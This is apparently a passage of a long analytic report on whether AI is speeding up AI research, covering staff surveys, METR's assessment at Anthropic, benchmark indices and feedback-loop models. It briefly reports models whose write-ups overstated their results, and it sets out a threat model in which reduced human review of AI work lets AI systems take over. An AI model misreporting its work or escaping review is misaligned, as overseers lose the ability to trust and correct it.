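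Respondents also estimated their past and future gains. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate relies on memory of a period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The respondents may have been doing work that AI suited better, but the trial's participants also mistakenly believed that AI had sped them up.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

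Anthropic's employees are more relevant to the assisted route than most of METR's respondents, because they use AI to build better AI. The company has surveyed them several times but has changed the question between surveys.

| Survey | People | What they estimated | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General staff survey, 2025 | 132 | How much more they got done with Claude | 50% more |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 | How much the model raised their productivity | 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% |
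| Mythos Preview, 2026 | 18 | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer | One said it already could |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | Their output compared with having no AI models | Median of about 4 times |

In the 2025 survey, Anthropic found that staff used Claude in 60% of their work. Both that share and the productivity gain were two to three times what staff recalled from a year before. Answers to such questions can be coarse. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, for example, staff choose from bands such as getting 20% to 40% more done in the same time.

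In a survey for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated gains in output of between 30% and 700%. The mean gain was 152%, or about 2.5 times as much output. The group was so small that removing one answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%. wunan, a LessWrong user, quotes figures from an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. A few high answers seem to have raised that mean too. METR (2026) has criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions about risk from such a small survey.

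The 18-person survey on Mythos Preview was about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, not about productivity. One respondent thought it already could, and four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, because that had happened with the previous model.

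The figure of 4 comes from a separate poll, in which Anthropic asked 130 respondents on research teams to consider only the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. This wording should exclude most of the work that people took on just because AI had made it easy, so it is a better question than one about speed. Even so, Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

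Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that researcher uplift at Anthropic was as high as 4 times. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that it was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for the engineering part of research. If convinced that it was 4 times, Greenblatt would have shortened their median forecast for the full automation of coding from four years to about 1.3. To settle the question, Greenblatt proposed that an outside group interview employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample.

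### Why self-reports mislead

To estimate how much AI helps them, people have to imagine doing the same work without it. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared such estimates with measured times for the same people. The developers thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. Some found working with AI less tiring, so they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

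People can also easily overlook the time they spend correcting a model. In one session that Anthropic describes, an employee asked Mythos Preview to write a technical tutorial and found four factual errors in it, some after asking the model to check its facts. Someone in that position could remember how quickly the first draft appeared and forget the time spent checking it.

First impressions of larger achievements can be just as unreliable. In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview, several employees said it had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each case and found that the contribution was real but smaller than described, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that people had overlooked.

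The 2025 trial provides a crude correction for self-reported gains. The developers believed they needed 80% of the usual time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they actually needed 119%, or 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated their output by the same factor, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7. The same correction would lower METR's median for speed from 3 to 2. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using much better models, but the calculation suggests that an error of this size would not eliminate the gains reported in 2026.

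### What the same question can show over time

Self-reports can still show a trend if the error stays the same. If people always claim 1.5 times their true gain, a rise in their answers from 2 to 3 still means their true gain rose by 50%. This requires similar people to answer the same question each time.

Anthropic's surveys do not meet this condition. The 4 for Mythos Preview and the 2.5 for Opus 4.6 are hard to compare because one is the median of 130 answers, the other is the mean of 16, and the respondents may have understood the two questions differently. The newer model therefore may not have helped about 60% more, as the ratio of the two figures would suggest. The steady rise since 2025 is good evidence that staff feel AI helps them more with each generation, but it does not reliably show how quickly the benefit is growing.

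METR plans to repeat its survey with the same participants, and could then compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report at that time. It also recommends surveying managers and people who study productivity, who might give less biased answers than people describing their own work.

Answers to the same survey question may become less comparable over time. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. The longer people work this way, the less they remember about how long the work used to take, so their estimates could become increasingly too high or too low. Trials have a similar problem, because the more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it.

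### How much help AI researchers are getting

The third premise of the argument for the assisted route is that people with the means and motive are already doing related work. Employees of leading AI companies clearly are, but it is harder to establish whether AI already helps them substantially. Neither of METR's trials timed anyone doing AI research at a leading company, so the evidence consists of surveys and estimates by people who study the question.

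Those estimates all still show a gain. Greenblatt doubts Anthropic's figure but puts the gain at about 1.55 times. METR's respondents report between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, and Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5. A gain of 1.5 times or more is therefore likely for researchers at the leading companies by mid-2026. A fourfold gain is possible but poorly supported. With Greenblatt's constants, a gain of 1.55 would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, and a gain of 4 would make it 1.75 times as fast.

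Developers' choices give some support to what they report. Some turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI, and the median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. These developers value the tools highly, but part of the reason may be that the tools make work easier, which does not necessarily produce more research.

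These findings all concern people who are already good at their jobs. METR's survey respondents had been programming for 12 years on average, and the developers in its trials were similarly experienced. They are the right people to study when considering a company that might build a self-replicating system as a by-product or automate its research step by step. But if someone wants to adapt an open-weight model or sponsor an agent, it matters more whether AI lets less skilled people do something they otherwise couldn't. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which less experienced workers gained the most from AI, but those studies measured performance in ordinary jobs, and building a self-replicating agent may require skills that such workers lack even with AI's help.

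## How fast AI companies are moving and what models achieve alone

Trials and surveys show how much AI helps individual people, who often misjudge the benefit. If AI makes a company's researchers more productive, the company's models should improve faster. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and thought AI was probably the main reason. A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had reported that two leading models, working alone, fell far short of matching a recent advance by human researchers. These two findings are roughly what one would expect if people and models together can do research that models cannot yet do alone. But most of METR's best evidence is secret, and nobody has tested the same model on the same research with and without human help.

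### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how fast Anthropic's research was moving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

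METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and learned when most employees had started using them, which let it place internal models on the same timeline as public ones. It worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

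Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's summary that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year appeared to equal that of the previous two years.

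### How the index turns test scores into a rate of progress

The public part of METR's case centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into one number, because models soon saturate any single benchmark. The index gets round this by estimating a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

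1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own capability. If *s* is 1, each further unit of capability takes the score to 73%, then 88%, 95% and 98%.

A rise in score from 95% to 98% raises the estimate of capability as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. An error of one percentage point moves the estimate about five times as far at 95% as at 50%. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so capability is hardest to estimate for the newest models, which matter most for detecting a change of pace.

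METR's main analysis found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. For each of METR's estimates, the table below shows how many months one year of progress at the new rate would have taken at the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Times the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
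| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | 24 (16 to 36) |

The confidence interval is well above 1, but Brinsa points out that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Capability has no natural unit, so the scores alone don't show how large the gap is between a hard benchmark and a very hard one, or how much progress a model has made by crossing it. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and METR's judgement of about 2 also depends on other evidence.

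The index can also miss progress that matters for research. An internal Anthropic model, known publicly only as Model 2, scored just 1.5 AECI points above earlier models, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates is about a month's progress. But on CoBench, which tests models on diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 found the root cause in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not train it in a broad range of other skills.

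### Compute, a single leap and tuning to tests

More training compute usually produces a better model, so faster growth in training compute could have explained the acceleration, but METR was confident that it was not the cause. Training compute may well have kept growing, but growth at the old rate would explain continued progress, not faster progress. METR's finding does not rule out Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute, since a company can use more compute to test ideas without using more to train its final models. The check that Anthropic dropped might have helped here, because it would have shown how much of the company's compute goes towards making models more capable.

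Anthropic may instead have made one large leap and then returned to its earlier pace. Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors, and some outsiders speculated that it was simply a much bigger model. Anthropic put its earlier trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line. If that leap was a one-off and nothing else changed, Anthropic would have gained 12.6 points instead of 6.8 in the six months after October 2025, or 1.85 times the old rate. Over a full year it would have gained 19.4 points instead of 13.6, or only 1.4 times the old rate. A single leap looks much like a lasting change of pace at first, so telling them apart requires results from later models.

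Results from those later models mostly suggest a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9, which Mowshowitz thinks rules out a single jump. METR found only that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible.

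The leap to Mythos Preview may still account for much of the year's extra progress. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have gained about 12.2 points more than the old trend predicted, and 5.8 of those points would come from the leap alone. This estimate is rough because METR's baseline may differ from Anthropic's trend line. The leap's share matters for deciding how much credit AI deserves, because Anthropic does not believe that AI's help with research produced the leap.

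Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. Companies can train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, and benchmarks consist largely of such tasks. If Anthropic did more of this after October 2025, its scores would have risen faster than its models' general usefulness. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists this among the reasons METR thinks its estimate might be too high. Another reason is that Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards seem unusually fast.

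METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make its acceleration look greater than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide to real ability. The published data do not show which explanation is right.

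### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's guess applies only to the current acceleration, and METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that AI did not produce the leap to Mythos Preview, because AI's share could have been small then and large by October 2026.

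METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. Brinsa reports that one researcher said AI let people test far more ideas, including some they would once have dropped to avoid a day or two of coding. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. In informal Slack polls, the average answer for October was that the best internal model sped up staff members' own work about 12-fold. METR gave this little weight, and the past record of such self-reports supports that caution.

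Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift from code output was much lower, at about 2.5, which with Greenblatt's constants makes AI progress about 1.4 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Part of the difference may be real change, since Kwa used data from the spring and models kept improving until October. Kwa also left out AI's help with work other than coding. If these don't explain the whole difference, METR's figure is too high or AI's share of it is smaller than 80%. If AI made progress about 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast, that would fit the productivity evidence better and would not have surprised METR.

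### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, but METR could disclose that this had happened. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

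Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

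The hidden evidence might make a stronger case than the published index does. But METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another team might have reached a factor of 1.5 from the same records. The doubling is therefore best treated as the opinion of informed and mostly independent experts. The public data support it but would also fit a considerably smaller number.

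### What Anthropic said in August

In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models up to July 15, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

METR read a private version in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

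The public wording was consistent with the private central estimate, but it would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, so readers could not have known that Anthropic was almost at the doubling that counts as an early warning under its own safety policy. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

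This was METR's second disagreement with Anthropic on the subject. In its review of the company's February report, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it, which is the assisted route as it would occur inside an AI company. Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's position. Cotra reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in November, it stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

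### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest of the industry

There is much less public evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes most of their new code, but these reports don't show how much faster the two companies' research has become. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI in 2026, but they were testing how well the company monitors its internal AI agents, not how fast its research was moving.

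Outsiders can compare the models that companies release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of capability by fitting different curves to past results and checking which best predicted results held back from the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Acceleration of this kind doesn't require AI to do any research, because people can discover a better training method that raises everyone's scores.

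The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival cannot easily explain why Anthropic's progress sped up again after October 2025. Improvements to the method could have contributed, however.

METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, or it could reflect differences in what each company lets outsiders see. The estimate for Anthropic rose when METR added unreleased models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have equally informative models that no outsider has measured. If OpenAI keeps its promise to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, an assessment there could show whether the doubling at Anthropic is typical.

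### What Claude does inside the company

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The timing suggests that AI is the most likely cause of the eightfold increase in code per engineer, but the figures don't measure how much of the progress in Anthropic's models came from AI.

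Some of the new work was useful but would never have been a priority. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Other work was urgent. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than a text description of the problem. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days.

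Anthropic also gives each new model the same miniature research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed up the code as much as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

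The 52-fold speedup would not necessarily carry over to Anthropic's real training runs. Anthropic cautions that the possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have presumably already removed the worst inefficiencies from the code they use for large models. Comparing Claude with people on the same task is more informative. In eleven months, Claude went from slightly worse than a skilled person with a working day to far better, on a task where it can repeatedly rewrite the code and time it.

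### Research that models have done alone

Agents have also succeeded at larger projects when people supplied the goal and a way of scoring progress. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%.

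The comparison was uneven because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of compute. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. But $18,000 is a small sum for an AI company, and enough agents working in parallel may be able to do 800 hours of work within days.

In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already described these failures well enough to measure them.

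Models have done much worse at research whose value is harder to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering without help. Those researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but the agents' weakness was in the research rather than in getting programs to run.

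*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested models on work closer to what AI would need to do to build a better successor. Models had to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

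A clear score does not guarantee success. Epoch AI could measure exactly how much each proposed method helped, as Anthropic could with its speed task, yet the models fell far short on Epoch AI's task. One likely reason is that this task called for a new idea, whereas a programmer can speed up code by combining many known tricks. But two newer models already knew of the human method, and although they did better, they still did not fully solve the task, so some of the difficulty must lie in making a method work once someone has thought of it.

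METR found a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses when it updated its own tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on skills relevant to accelerating AI research. METR grades a task by how long it takes a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

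That is only about 11% faster than the doubling every four months that METR had found before, so progress by this measure has barely accelerated. This is a reason to be careful with the doubling at Anthropic. Both findings can be true, because METR tested public models from several companies here, while the case for Anthropic's acceleration depends partly on unreleased models.

The update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is more relevant to AI research because designing a good test requires deciding what is worth finding out.

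Anthropic's own estimate agrees with these results. The company thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85% on CoBench, well above Model 2's 62.8%. METR likewise reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

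### What the contrast means for the second premise

The second premise of the argument for the assisted route is that a model working with people can produce a dangerous system at a lower level of ability than it would need alone. Anthropic's experience seems to fit this premise. Its research has sped up, probably in large part because of AI, even though the models involved cannot do the most important research by themselves. Someone who looked only at what the models fail to do alone would have expected much less change at the company.

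These studies don't directly measure the gap between how fast companies are moving and what models achieve alone, however. METR studied a whole company with many internal models over a year, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues studied particular public or borrowed agents on a few tasks. Part of the contrast may also arise because Anthropic's researchers set their own goals and can drop a problem that AI is bad at for another, while a model taking a test has to attempt the problem it is given.

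Speeding up research is also different from reaching a goal with a weaker model. An AI that made every engineer 10% faster would speed up a company's progress, even if it contributed none of the difficult ideas and the engineers could have managed without it. The premise would still hold, but the company would reach the goal only slightly sooner because of the model. Faster progress on benchmarks is not evidence about self-replication in particular.

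Two sets of Anthropic's figures come closer to showing how people and a model complement each other, because both involve a person and a model working on the same problem. In the first, which covers employees' sessions with Claude on open-ended problems, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions by May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A test that forbids help would count all the other sessions as failures, though some may have succeeded after a single remark from an engineer. Anthropic doesn't report how many did, and it used another Claude model to judge which sessions had succeeded. But the share of sessions in which a person could have made the difference fell from about 74% to 24%, so any advantage from human help on this kind of work may not last long.

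The second set concerns choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed Claude only what had happened up to then. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Suppose researchers go wrong at one decision in four. Claude would then have the better suggestion at

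0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.31,

or 31% of all decisions. Letting Claude make every choice would be a mistake, but so would ignoring it, and a team that could always recognise the better suggestion would outperform both. The difficulty is in recognising it. The judge in Anthropic's comparison, again a Claude model, could see how each session had turned out, and a researcher making the decision cannot.

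A direct test of the premise would give the same research problems to a model alone and to engineers working with that model, and repeat this for several generations of models. If engineers with one model solved half of the problems, and no model matched that alone until nine months later, the assisted route would have a nine-month lead on that kind of work. Anthropic's study of weak supervisors compared people against agents but had no group in which the two worked together. The test would need new engineers for each generation, since those who had already solved a problem would know the answer. But it would avoid the difficulty that spoiled METR's second productivity trial, because nobody would have to work without AI.

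## Whether faster research compounds while people remain involved

Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as before, with people still directing the research. The company might stay at this pace, or the better models it now gets sooner might speed up work on their successors, so that the pace keeps rising. A rising pace would bring self-replicating AI much closer, and it could happen without any model doing the research alone. Rough estimates suggest that this feedback is still too weak to keep the pace rising by itself, but they are uncertain, and it may already be strong enough.

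### One-off gains and loops

An AI company's models are both its tools and its products. A better model helps the staff build the next one sooner, and that model helps them more. By contrast, when a biology laboratory buys a better microscope, its work speeds up only once, because its discoveries do not improve the microscope.

Whether faster research compounds depends on how large a further gain each gain produces. Suppose AI makes research 10% faster, and the resulting better models add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain levels off at 20%. If each gain instead leads to a slightly larger one, such as 10%, then 11%, then 12.1%, research keeps getting faster until something else limits it.

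People can be an essential part of this loop. If a company's model writes the code while 1,000 employees choose the ideas and approve the results, the model could not build its successor without them. The loop still runs if each new model makes the same 1,000 people more productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This definition holds the number of staff constant, so it covers a company whose staff are indispensable.

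Removing the people would not guarantee acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the intelligence explosion I. J. Good predicted might not follow, because the difficulty of making new discoveries may increase faster than the machines improve.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that shared improvements can also make a whole industry's progress self-amplifying, even when no single company's is. Suppose each gain at any of four companies leads to a further gain 0.4 times as large at that company, and 0.25 times as large at each of the three rivals that copy its methods. Within a single company, successive gains would shrink. Across all four, each gain would lead to further gains totaling 0.4 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.15 times its size, so progress would accelerate. If one company stopped, the total would fall to 0.4 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.9 and the acceleration would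 fade.

### The feedback model

Cunningham and colleagues build their model of a single loop from four relationships:

1. Research effort, which combines the work of staff, experiments and AI agents, produces better algorithms.
2. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same training compute produces a more capable model.
3. The more capable model raises research effort, even if the company hires nobody and buys no computers.
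4. Each further gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

The first three keep the loop going and the fourth holds it back. Multiplying three quantities shows which side wins:

loop strength = return to research × effort gained per point × points gained from better algorithms.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort has to triple every year for efficiency to triple every year, the return is 1. Past results suggest that tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula uses natural logarithms, so its last quantity is about 6.5 points per unit of log efficiency.

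If the numbers of staff and computers stop growing, progress accelerates when the loop strength is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. At exactly 1, efficiency keeps multiplying by the same factor every year.

For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have all been growing roughly threefold a year. The loop strength then exceeds 1 only if a model that is one point better makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop strength is then

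1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59.

Tripling efficiency adds seven points, which nearly doubles research effort. But the next tripling takes longer, because it would need three times the effort to happen as quickly.

The table below compares this case with one in which each point adds twice as much. It assumes that staff and computers stay constant, that the first tripling takes a year, and that a fixed amount of effort always adds the same amount of efficiency. Without help from better models, efficiency would rise from 1 to 3 to 5 instead of 1 to 3 to 9.

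| Effort gained per point | Loop strength | Months taken by each successive tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.59 | 12, 19, 30, 47 |
| 18% | 1.17 | 12, 10, 8, 7 |

In the second case, any number of triplings would take less than six years in total. No real process could continue like that, so some limit would eventually stop it.

A loop strength below 1 can still make progress much faster, because companies do keep hiring people and buying computers. The loop amplifies the progress that this growth produces, eventually by a factor of

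1 / (1 − loop strength).

A feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 would double the pace of algorithmic progress and keep it there, so the doubling at Anthropic is compatible with a loop that never runs away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also concludes that rapid progress does not by itself imply a runaway loop, and adds that a company can pass the point of self-amplification before anyone sees its progress speed up.

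### How far to trust the estimate

The threefold annual gain in efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, the first and most general stage of training a model. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for the whole process, one of 3.5 times a year and one of 10 times. If efficiency grows tenfold while effort only triples, the return to research is

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1.

Each point then has to make research only about 7% more productive for the acceleration to be self-sustaining. The estimated 9% would exceed that, giving a loop strength of 1.2.

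But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. How much this added to total effort depends on the initial share, which OpenAI did not publish.

Another way to estimate the gain per point uses companies' budgets. If companies spend efficiently, the gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and if the number is at the low end, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company publishes this share. This method makes self-sustaining acceleration look further away than engineers' reports do, but it relies on a trade-off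 between better models and more copies that nobody has measured for current agents.

In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call their estimate very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also predates METR's findings at Anthropic, and the gain per point appears to be rising. On these figures, the loop is more likely below the dividing line than above it, but it may soon rise above it.

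### The slowest step

The feedback model treats research effort as one quantity, but research consists of many steps, and AI speeds up some more than others. Amdahl's law gives the result. If a share *h* of the work stays at human speed and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast, the whole goes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times as fast. If 10% of the work stays at human speed, making the other 90% 20 times as fast makes the whole 6.9 times as fast. Even if AI did the 90% instantly, the whole could go at most 10 times as fast.

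Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If AI writes it in one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three, and review takes up two thirds of the time. Even if AI wrote it instantly, the change would still take two hours, a fifth of the original time. To speed up further, the company would have to reduce the time people spend on review.

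A company under pressure to go faster could trust AI to check the code, or let people check less of it. Cotra described the resulting dilemma in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that researches careers and global problems. Checking everything slows research, but relying on AI's work without good grounds for trusting it could give AI systems the power to take over. The bottleneck of human checking is therefore partly a choice, and a company can remove it, but doing so reduces human control.

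The shortage of compute for experiments is harder to remove, because trusting AI more does not create more computers. How much the shortage matters depends on how well good ideas can make up for fewer experiments. Greenblatt's formula for research speed assumes they can to a fair extent. With compute fixed, it implies that a researcher uplift of 100 makes research 12.6 times as fast. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5 instead of 1, and the weights stay the same, the same uplift makes research only 2.2 times as fast, and no larger uplift could make it noticeably faster.

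Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. A company could learn more by randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

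Research judgment might be the hardest limit to overcome, since models have done much worse at choosing and designing research than at carrying it out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because AI's contributions so far seem to be the easy ones, like the apples on the lowest branches. A company that has just acquired such an agent might progress quickly until it runs out of easy improvements.

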